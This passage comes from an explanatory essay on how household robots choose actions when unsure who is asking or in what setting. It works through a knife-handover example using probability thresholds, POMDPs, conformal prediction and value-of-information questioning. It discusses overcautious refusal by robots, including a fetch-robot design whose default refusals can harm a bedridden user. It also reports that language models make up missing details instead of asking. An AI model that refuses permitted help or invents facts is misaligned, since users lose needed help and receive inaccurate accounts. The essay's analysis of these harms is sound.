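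The choice of test subjects can make a margin look safer than it is. At a threshold of 25, an early program from ROC accepted 2% of fourteen-year-olds and 29.5% of twenty-year-olds. A manufacturer that tested its robot mostly on fourteen-year-olds would learn little about whether the robot would serve wine to a twenty-year-old where the drinking age is 21.

Developers could also submit software that classified people only as above or below the age limit. It performed no better than software that estimated an age and compared it with the limit. A designer can therefore keep the estimate without worse performance, and the robot can use it to apply different margins for wine and knives.

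### Looking again

So far, the robot has had to decide immediately, but it could instead turn on a light or move closer, then take another reading. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a mathematical model for choosing between acting now and finding out more. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) traces it to work by Åström in 1965, which Cassandra and colleagues later adapted for AI.

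The designer specifies the possible states, the actions, how each action may change the state, how likely each reading is in each state, and how good or bad the results are. The robot cannot observe the state directly, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) explains that the robot chooses the best action for this belief instead of assuming that one state is true. The robot updates the belief after each reading, much as the filter for room labels did.

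When asked for the knife, the robot can hand it over, refuse, or look again. Let *V*(*p*) be the lowest expected harm among these options when the probability of a child is *p*.

*V*(*p*) = min { 100*p*, 1 − *p*, *k* + Σ *P*(*o*) × *V*(*p*ₒ) }

Here *k* is the harm of the delay, *o* is a possible new reading, and *p*ₒ is the probability of a child after that reading. The sum averages over what the robot might see next. Looking again is worthwhile only if some reading could lead to a different action.

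Suppose the robot can move closer and get a new reading that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of those in the earlier readings. The table does not yet include the harm caused by the delay.

| Face, voice | Probability of a child | Best action now | Expected harm now | With up to one more reading | With up to two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, adult | 0.007 | hand over | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
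| adult, child | 0.10 | refuse | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| child, adult | 0.36 | refuse | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| child, child | 0.90 | refuse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The third row, where the face suggests a child and the voice an adult, shows the benefit of planning more than one step ahead. One new "adult" reading lowers the probability of a child from 36% to 2.9%. This is still above 1/101, so the robot would refuse whatever the new reading was. A robot that considered only one more reading would therefore see no benefit in looking again. But two "adult" readings in a row lower the probability to about 0.16%, so a robot that plans two steps ahead keeps looking, and its expected harm falls from 0.64 to 0.15.

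Across all 1,000 requests, allowing up to two more readings reduces expected harm from 0.62 to 0.09. Even if the delay for each reading added 0.1 to the harm, looking again would be worthwhile in the first three rows. These figures depend on the new readings being independent, so the robot should change the light or the viewpoint before it looks again.

Larger problems are much harder to solve. With two possible readings at each step, 20 steps can produce more than a million different sequences of readings. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* notes that finding an exact best solution is computationally intractable, but that methods that evaluate only a sample of the possibilities have made the approach practical for many realistic robots. According to the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), some algorithms also guarantee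 a level of performance. Such a guarantee applies to the designer's model, so it offers little protection if the model contains the wrong error rates.

A POMDP can also represent doubt about what matters morally. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a 2016 design by Abel and colleagues in which the robot has to learn a hidden utility function. In a kitchen, such a robot might be sure it is serving a fifteen-year-old but unsure whether the family minds.

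### Worst cases and limits on probability

Sometimes nobody knows the probabilities well enough to use them this way. *Personalized patient care under uncertainty* (2024), a set of slides about medical decisions, points out that a credible answer to a patient's question about risk may be a range, such as 20% to 40%. Similarly, if nobody has measured how often a household robot's two sensors make the same mistake, the chance of a child after two "adult" reports might be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.7%.

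A *worst-case rule* chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Its strictest form ignores probabilities. The worst result of handing over the knife has a harm of 100, and the worst result of refusing has a harm of 1, so the robot always refuses, however unlikely the greater harm is. A milder form assumes the least favourable probability in the range. Here that is 2.7%, which is above 1/101, so the robot again refuses everyone.

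The worst-case rule may well be sensible for a household whose sensors are largely untested. Refusing everyone has an expected harm of 0.80 whether or not the sensors share their errors. Handing over the knife after two "adult" reports has an expected harm of 0.62 if the errors are independent and 2.08 if the voice classifier repeats the face classifier's report. If these are the only possibilities, handing it over has the lower expected harm only when the chance of repetition is below about 12%. Under the worst-case rule, the robot refuses, giving up a possible 0.18 reduction in expected harm to avoid a possible increase of 1.28.

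*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) mentions a planner that can treat uncertainty about other agents' actions pessimistically, optimistically or in a way that avoids blame, without using probabilities. The paper also describes a framework, the Ethically Compliant Autonomous System, that finds the plan that does its ordinary task best while satisfying a constraint that represents a moral principle.

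A constraint can also limit the probability of a violation. Suppose the robot may give the knife to at most 5% of the children who ask. The designer ranks the combinations of readings from the most adults per child to the fewest, then allows handovers for each in turn until the next would break the limit. If the robot hands over the knife only when both reports are "adult", 4 of the 200 children receive it, or 2%. Also allowing handovers when only the voice suggests a child would raise this to 10%, so the designer stops at the first combination. This is the same policy as before, with an expected harm of 0.62.

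If the limit is 1% instead of 5%, the robot has to refuse everyone unless it chooses at random, because even the safest combination lets through 2%. Handing over the knife in a random half of the cases with that combination would meet the limit and reduce expected harm from 0.80 to about 0.71. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies from their planner, partly because they think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. A cook might also object if the robot refused her a knife that it had given her in identical circumstances the day before.

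Sometimes the planner has no acceptable plan because none can satisfy a constraint. In the knife example, the robot can always stay within the limit by refusing. But if someone urgently needs medicine and might be allergic to it, either giving or withholding it could break the household's limits.

### Actions that suit every plausible context

The robot may not need to determine who is asking if one action is acceptable either way. It can list the acceptable actions for each context that remains plausible and choose the best action that appears on every list. In the lift study, for example, respondents wanted a robot with urgent mail to start a conversation regardless of who the person was.

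In the kitchen, the robot could offer to slice the bread itself. An adult may prefer to do it herself, and a child might come too close to the blade, so suppose slicing has a harm of 0.2 whoever is asking. Like drug A, slicing is best in neither context, because giving an adult the knife and refusing a child both have a harm of 0. But a robot that always sliced the bread would not need to know anyone's age, and its expected harm would be 0.2, less than a third of the threshold rule's 0.62.

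The result depends on which contexts the robot counts as plausible. If it dropped every context with a probability below 1%, it would treat two "adult" reports as proof that the person is an adult and hand over the knife. It would give the knife to four children in 1,000 requests, and expected harm would be 0.48. Ignoring a small probability is a bad idea when the possible harm is large and the safer action has so little downside.

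A robot that compared the expected harm of all three actions would refuse after two "child" reports and slice the bread in every other case, for an expected harm of 0.18. If the voice classifier merely repeated the face classifier's reports and this went unnoticed, the expected harm would rise only to 0.23, compared with 2.08 when the robot could only hand over the knife or refuse. In this example, adding a harmless option protects against sensor errors better than improving the threshold. This works only if the person wanted sliced bread, and someone who needs the knife to open a parcel would need a different alternative.

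### When moral theories conflict

Kolker and colleagues designed a planner for cases in which outcomes are uncertain and moral theories disagree about them. It uses *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. Before acting, the decision-maker imagines each possible outcome and considers whether the decision would still seem justified looking back from it.

In one of their examples, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because it knew the risk and had good reason to accept it. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives.

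The planner first removes plans that are clearly inferior, meaning that another plan is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. It then constructs an argument in favour of each remaining plan from the viewpoint of each possible outcome. An outcome of a rival plan attacks this argument under a moral theory if both of these conditions hold:

- the rival outcome is better according to that theory
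- the rival plan also had the better expected result according to that theory when the decision was made

The planner then calculates each plan's *non-acceptability* by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on its argument and adding up the results. It chooses the plan with the lowest total. Because of the second condition, bad luck alone does not count against a plan. If a robot considered only expected harm and handed over the knife despite a 0.7% chance that the recipient was a child, its decision would have a non-acceptability of zero.

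The main test is an old ethical dilemma. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. In the simplest version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so he has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death is valued at −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

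The experiments used a longer version with ten-minute steps and a delivery after 200 minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance once hers is gone. Someone may catch Hal on the way, and he can leave money to compensate Carla. Kolker and colleagues varied which moral theories the planner considered and which took priority.

When Hal's and Carla's welfare had equal priority, the planner chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's welfare came first, Hal had to wait at home because no risk to her was acceptable. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, with the same priority as both people's welfare, did not change the decision but raised its non-acceptability to 0.237. When Hal's welfare was put ahead of Carla's and theft with compensation was allowed, Hal left the larger sum of money, and the non-acceptability was 0.147.

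Stealing had a smaller advantage than these descriptions suggest. It improved Hal's expected utility from −10.21 to −8.93 but reduced Carla's from 0 to −1.10. The net gain is only 0.18, so a modest change in the invented probabilities might reverse the choice. The results show that the planner responds to different moral priorities, but they can't establish whether Hal should steal.

Hal also knows that he has no insulin and that the house belongs to Carla, but he is uncertain about what will happen next. A household robot may instead be uncertain about who is asking, though a designer could treat that missing fact as part of the outcome. Handing over the knife after two "adult" reports would then have a 0.7% chance of the outcome "a child has a knife". If the planner gave equal priority to expected harm and a rule against giving children knives, handing it over would have a non-acceptability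 of about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for refusing. If the rule came first and even a small chance of breaking it counted as a violation, the robot would refuse.

Each configuration took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, so Kolker and colleagues recommend their current method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

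### Putting numbers on harms

The main objection to choosing actions by expected harm is that people have to put numbers on the harms before a robot can do the calculation. Kolker and colleagues argue that there is no clear or agreed way to reduce every outcome to a single number. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, then ten injuries are as bad as one death, which most people would find hard to accept. The philosopher Fred Feldman uses Jackson's example in a paper arguing that expected utility does not answer the charge that utilitarianism is impractical.

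Fixed rules often imply these values without stating them. A robot that acts on the most probable context makes the same choices as one that treats giving a child a knife as exactly as bad as refusing an adult. This is why the original robot did so badly. A robot that hands over the knife only when the chance of a child is below 1% acts as if giving a child a knife were 99 times as bad as refusing an adult. Giving one person's welfare absolute priority, as in one version of Hal's case, implies that no benefit to the other person could justify even a small risk to the first.

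The same reasoning applies to the age checks. Suppose a household receives four requests from adults for every one from a minor, and its robot uses Regula's software. Choosing a threshold of 25 over 22 makes sense only if accepting a minor is at least 13 times as bad as sending an adult for a check, and choosing it over 28 makes sense only if accepting a minor is less than about 128 times as bad. The second figure is rough because so few minors pass at 25 or 28. A family that picked 25 because shops use it has accepted a ratio in this range, probably without knowing it.

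The exact number often makes no difference. With the original sensors and only two possible actions, the robot should hand over the knife after two "adult" reports and refuse otherwise. This holds as long as giving a child the knife is between 9 and 144 times as bad as refusing an adult. A family might find it easier to agree on that range than on an exact number such as 100.

The reply has limits. A person can follow a rule because it is easy to explain, or because the law requires it, without accepting the trade-off it implies. Writing the number down also doesn't settle who should choose it. A manufacturer that had to pay for injuries but not for refusals would have a reason to replace 100 with 1,000. The robot would then refuse everyone, and a woman who was refused her own bread knife might blame the camera when the cause was the manufacturer's number.

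## Asking a person, refusing and stopping

A robot that cannot determine the context can ask a person, refuse the request, wait or stop. Each of these *fallback actions* can be wrong, though designers often treat them as the safe choice. A tired parent may approve a request without looking, and a robot that refuses to fetch a painkiller may leave someone in pain. Designers therefore have to judge a fallback action by its expected harm, like any other action.

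### Sets of options

A robot can use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, to decide when to ask a person. The method produces a set of options instead of a single best guess, and the set contains the right option at a rate the designer chooses, such as 85%. The robot acts if the set contains only one option and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

Suppose the designer has 400 calibration cases, with the right option recorded in each. The designer takes the score the robot's software gave each right option, ranks these scores from highest to lowest, and uses the 341st as a cut-off. In a new case, the set contains every option that scores at or above the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 400, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in a combined ranking, so it reaches the cut-off with a probability of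 at least 341/401, just over 85%. With *N* cases and a permitted error rate of ε, the cut-off is score number (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

This argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate. Poor scores lower the cut-off, so the sets grow and the robot asks more often.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The system, KnowNo, has the language model write four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and scores all five. Conformal prediction then selects the set from these five.

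In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo with a target success rate of 85% chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. The language model's first choice alone was right in 62%. A simpler rule, which added options until their scores reached a fixed total, needed help in 81% of trials to match KnowNo's 87%. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, KnowNo still met the target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials. These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably need less help.

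KnowNo mostly resolves doubt about what the user wants. Its guarantee assumes that the text describing the scene is correct, and Ren and colleagues list this assumption as part of their main limitation. If camera software described a six-year-old's request as "an adult is asking", the language model's input would contain no sign of the error, and the robot would not ask about the person's age.

The guarantee also counts all errors equally. Suppose the designer of the knife robot applies conformal prediction to the labels "adult" and "child", with the posterior probabilities as scores and the usual 1,000 requests as calibration cases. With a target of 90%, every prediction set contains only one label, so the robot never asks, and it gives the knife to 56 children. With a target of 95%, it asks only when the face suggests a child and the voice an adult, and it gives the knife to 20 children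 without asking. Both versions meet their targets because the targets are averages over all requests, most of which come from adults.

The designer could instead calibrate on children alone. With the same 95% target, the set would then include "child" unless both readings were "adult", and only four children would get the knife without the robot asking first. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) similarly criticizes the standard method for not accounting for the conditions in which a robot operates. Conditions also change after calibration. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists this among the main difficulties in robotics, along with people labeling only some of the cases.

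### Asking less, and asking about more

In *CoFineLLM* (2025), Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros tried to reduce the number of questions by training a small language model with a penalty for sets that contained the right action and at least one other. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95%, the robot asked at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. The share of missions with a correct plan stayed at 98.7%. Because each mission has many steps, half of the missions still involved at least one question. The benefit also shrank as the target rose. At 96%, the robot asked at 13.3% of steps, compared with 14.4% after ordinary training.

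KnowNo assumed that the robot could carry out whatever plan it chose. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their software predicts the results of ten possible movements and adds "none of the above" to the list. If the set contains only that option, the robot asks a person to take over the controls. In one example, the robot has to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, overconfident software will pick one of them even though the user may be left-handed. In tests with a real arm, asking for clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration, which is only three more successes in 20 trials.

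*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that decides when to ask its user a question. It generates possible answers, estimates how much each would improve its next action, and asks only if the average improvement is worth the user's trouble. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions asked about five times as many and satisfied 44%. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a program that always asked. Another language model played the user, so the results don't account for people getting tired of questions.

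Language models without such a calculation tend to ask too few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes two earlier tests. In one, all ten models asked too little, and this worsened as conversations went on. In the other, models made up missing details instead of asking for them. *CLARA* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in image-processing models given vague commands.

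Sometimes the robot can find the answer itself. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes an unclear request from an incomplete view, and has the robot look again before it asks a person.

### What a question is worth in the kitchen

Suppose the household robot can message a parent to ask whether the person requesting the knife is an adult or a child. Each question causes a harm of 0.1 from the interruption and delay. The answer is right 98% of the time for both adults and children, and its errors are independent of the sensors' errors. The robot asks whenever the answer could change its action. Otherwise, it follows the threshold rule and hands over the knife only if the probability that the person is a child is below 1/101.

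| Policy | Requests with a question | Children given the knife, of 200 | Adults refused, of 800 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threshold rule, no questions | 0% | 4 | 224 | 0.62 |
| ask, answers right 98% of the time | 74% | 0.4 | 94 | 0.21 |
| ask, answers right 90% of the time | 58% | 0.4 | 282 | 0.38 |
| ask, but the parent always answers "adult" | 74% | 20 | 80 | 2.15 |

Asking cuts expected harm by two thirds, but the robot has to ask about three requests in four. If answers are right only 90% of the time and the robot accounts for this, it asks only after two "adult" reports. When only the voice suggests a child, the robot refuses without asking, because even an "adult" answer would leave a 1.2% probability that the person is a child.

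Even with the better answers, the robot does not ask when the face suggests a child and the voice an adult. One "adult" answer would lower the probability of a child from 36% to 1.1%, which is still slightly too high for the robot to hand over the knife, so asking would not change what it does. REVOIR would not ask either, because it calculates the value of only one question at a time. If the robot could ask a second person who answered independently, the expected harm of these requests would fall from 0.64 to 0.20, including the penalty for asking both questions.

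Offering to slice the bread without asking any questions is still slightly better than asking, with an expected harm of 0.18. A robot that could do both would ask only after two "adult" reports, which would lower the expected harm to 0.14.

### Tired, hurried and badly placed respondents

In the table's last row, the parent always answers "adult" without looking. This is right 97.3% of the time, because 720 of the 740 questions concern adults. A manufacturer that checked only overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference between this and 98%, but expected harm is ten times as high and well above the 0.80 that results from refusing everyone.

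A busy parent could fall into this habit. With three requests a day, the robot sends the parent about two questions, and only one question in 37 is about a request from a child, or about one every 17 days. Hospital staff similarly respond more slowly, or not at all, to alarms that are nearly always false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Better sensors would mean fewer questions, but they would also make the dangerous cases rarer and easier to miss, as with Uber's operator.

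*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns that too many questions overload the person answering them. It recommends offering a few specific actions to choose from, because a yes-or-no answer may not resolve the problem.

The form of a question can greatly affect how accurately people answer it. *How are your robot friends doing?* (2020) describes a study in which people controlled one robot remotely and then reported the states of other robots on their team. Their accuracy was 54% with a text questionnaire, 42% with a matching exercise, and 21% with a version that asked about only some of the possible states. Guessing would have scored 33%. The study was small and tested memory, but it suggests that a manufacturer should try its questions on people before relying on the answers.

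Suggestive questions may mislead people less when a robot asks them. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which witnesses to a scene heard questions that mentioned objects that had not been there. When a human asked the questions, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of people who had not heard the false information. A small humanoid robot using the same script had no such effect. This is mildly reassuring, although it doesn't address distraction, such as when a parent glances at a phone while driving.

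Some people the robot asks cannot see enough to answer well. A remote worker, like the one in Michigan who gave Waymo's car the wrong answer about the school bus, depends on the vehicle's cameras. A parent at work who sees only the dark image that misled the face classifier may make the same mistake, so the parent's answer is not independent evidence.

The person asking for the knife is easier to reach but has a reason to lie. Suppose half of the children say they are adults, while adults still answer correctly 98% of the time. If the robot assumes that children are as honest as adults, expected harm is 1.17, nearly twice as high as when it asks no questions. If the robot knows how often children lie, it asks only after two "adult" reports, and expected harm is 0.49.

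### Questions that imply consent

*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) found that people could work out what a robot was unsure about from its questions. People may also conclude that the robot is willing to do what it is asking about.

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, point out that many robots ask for clarification as soon as they find a phrase ambiguous, before they check whether the request is acceptable. If somebody tells such a robot to punch "the student" and there are two students, it asks which one. Even if it then refuses to punch the first student, it has implied that it might have punched the second. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people judged a wrong act more acceptable after hearing a robot ask this kind of question.

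Their solution is for the robot to first simulate every interpretation of the request and remove those that are forbidden or impossible. If several remain, the robot asks the person about those. If one remains, it says it assumes the person meant that one, then goes ahead. If none remain, it explains why it cannot carry out any of them. For example, if someone asks for "the vase" and the robot is not allowed to touch the fragile one, it brings the plastic one and explains why.

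Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos in which a man asks a Pepper robot to steal a cash box. In one, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it explains that it can steal neither because stealing is forbidden. There was strong evidence that people who saw the question rated the theft as more permissible than those who saw the explanation, and overwhelming evidence that they thought the robot would also rate it as more permissible. Since every participant saw one of these two replies, the experiment cannot show whether the question made the theft seem more permissible, the explanation made it seem less so, or both.

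A robot that asks a six-year-old whether he wants the bread knife or the small knife implies that he may have one. The check by Jackson and Williams would prevent this only if the robot recognised him as a child. If it mistook him for an adult, both knives would pass the check. The robot should therefore determine who is asking for a knife before it offers a choice.

### When a refusal does harm

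In *Good Things Come in Trees*, Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues (2024) advise designers of robots that fetch objects to err on the side of caution. They reason that the average user can get the object without help, so a refusal is inconvenient but leaves that user no worse off than without the robot.

This is true of a healthy adult who wants a bread knife from a drawer, but not of a woman who cannot get out of bed and needs her tablets from the kitchen. She is a likely user, since the paper's introduction opens with robots that assist people with impaired mobility, sight or hearing. A home without a robot may also be the wrong comparison. If her family has cancelled a carer's afternoon visit because the robot can fetch things, a refusal leaves her worse off than she was before they bought it.

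The fetch robot's other rules can make this worse. The designers want it to deny most dangerous or "mind-altering" objects to anyone who seems extremely angry, and to apply extra checks to people in other negative moods, but someone in severe pain may look angry or distressed. If the robot denies a request for medicine that someone could overdose on, it also restarts the four-hour cool-down, so the person's next request may face tighter restrictions. The designers intended this rule to protect against overdose and suicide, and it gives some protection, but after a mistaken refusal it restricts the person as if they had already taken a dose.

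The best policy depends heavily on the object. Suppose an adult urgently needs medicine, so refusing has a harm of 50 instead of 1, while giving the medicine to a child still has a harm of 100. The robot should then hand it over whenever the probability that the person is a child is below one third, instead of below 1% as with the knife. With the original sensors and the same share of requests from children, expected harm is 6.0 under this rule, 11.6 under the knife's threshold, and 40 if the robot refuses everyone. A manufacturer that made refusal the default for every object would therefore be using the worst of these three policies for medicine.

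Refusing a child can also cause harm. If most users can get an object without the robot, so can many six-year-olds. Suppose one in ten refused children takes the knife from the drawer, with the same harm of 100 as if the robot had handed it over. The expected harm of refusing everyone then rises from 0.80 to 2.80. A robot that refuses a child should therefore call an adult or offer to slice the bread instead of simply rolling away.

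People will disagree about some of these decisions even when they know all the facts. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, generates scenarios designed so that reasonable observers could disagree about what the robot should do. Its tasks include fetching objects and helping people move around. A household should at least be able to set different defaults for a knife and for urgent medicine.

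### When standing still is safe

Stopping is usually safe if the robot is stable, holds nothing dangerous, is not in anyone's way, and is not supporting or protecting anyone. A robot that loses track of a toddler while vacuuming can stop with only a delay. A robot that stops while helping an elderly man out of a chair may leave him half standing, with no safe way up or down. Cutting the power can be worse, because a two-legged robot that needs power to balance may fall on him.

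The right place to stop also depends on the context. Cruise's car had a pedestrian trapped underneath and should have stayed where it was instead of pulling over. A car on a railway crossing should usually move off it, even if its software can't reliably identify what lies ahead. In a house fire, a robot that stops in the hallway may block the only way out. A robot that can't reliably identify its context may therefore also be unable to determine whether it can stop safely.

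Designers can reduce this problem by making more of a task safe to interrupt. For example, the robot can carry the knife in a closed holder, so that a sudden stop does not leave a bare blade at the height of a child's face. Before lifting someone, it can also check whether it could lower them safely from every point in the movement.

A robot can learn when to stop from the people who watch it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that records the robot's state when a person ends a run as unsafe, for example because a collision seems imminent. From these records, the method learns a wider region of states that should contain the next such error with a chosen probability, and the robot can then treat states in that region as possibly unsafe. The method depends on people noticing the danger, so it would probably miss a handover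 to a child who looks like an adult.

A company can also stop a whole fleet, but Waymo refused to do so during school-bus hours in Austin. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for this decision and whether outsiders should have a say. He points out that Waymo had less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. A reader of his post replied that driverless cars might still save lives overall even if they were worse than people in a few rare situations. That is a reasonable argument against withdrawing the cars altogether, but a much weaker one against pausing them for a few hours on school days.

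### Designing the fallback

A robot should prefer steps it can undo while it is unsure of the context. While it waits for the parent's answer, it can put the bread and the board on the table but leave the knife in the drawer. It should not treat silence as approval. Reversible steps can also reduce the number of questions the robot asks. When users could easily correct REVOIR after it acted, it often acted first and relied on the correction. That approach works when a mistake is easy to fix, such as putting the wrong milk in tea, but not when it could injure someone, such as giving a child a knife.

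A robot that has stopped should make a separate check before it moves again, which Cruise's car did not do before it pulled away. A household robot that stops because a toddler is near its wheels should find the toddler before it moves. A camera image that doesn't show the child is not enough, because the child may be below or behind the camera.

The person who answers a question should see the evidence. When someone asks for the knife, the robot should show a live picture of who is asking, name the object, and state what it will do after each answer. It should leave out its own guess, since a hurried parent may just repeat it. It should also offer "I can't tell" as an answer and ask about one fact at a time. Waymo's question combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant that either one was false. Nobody has established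 whether the wording contributed to the mistake.

The robot should record the inferred context, its probability, the picture it sent, the answer it received and the action it took. If a child gets the knife, this record can show whether the sensors or the parent made the mistake. When the family later confirms who was asking, the manufacturer can measure how often answers are right, separately for children and adults. The record would contain pictures of children at home, so the family should decide how long the robot keeps it and who else may see it.
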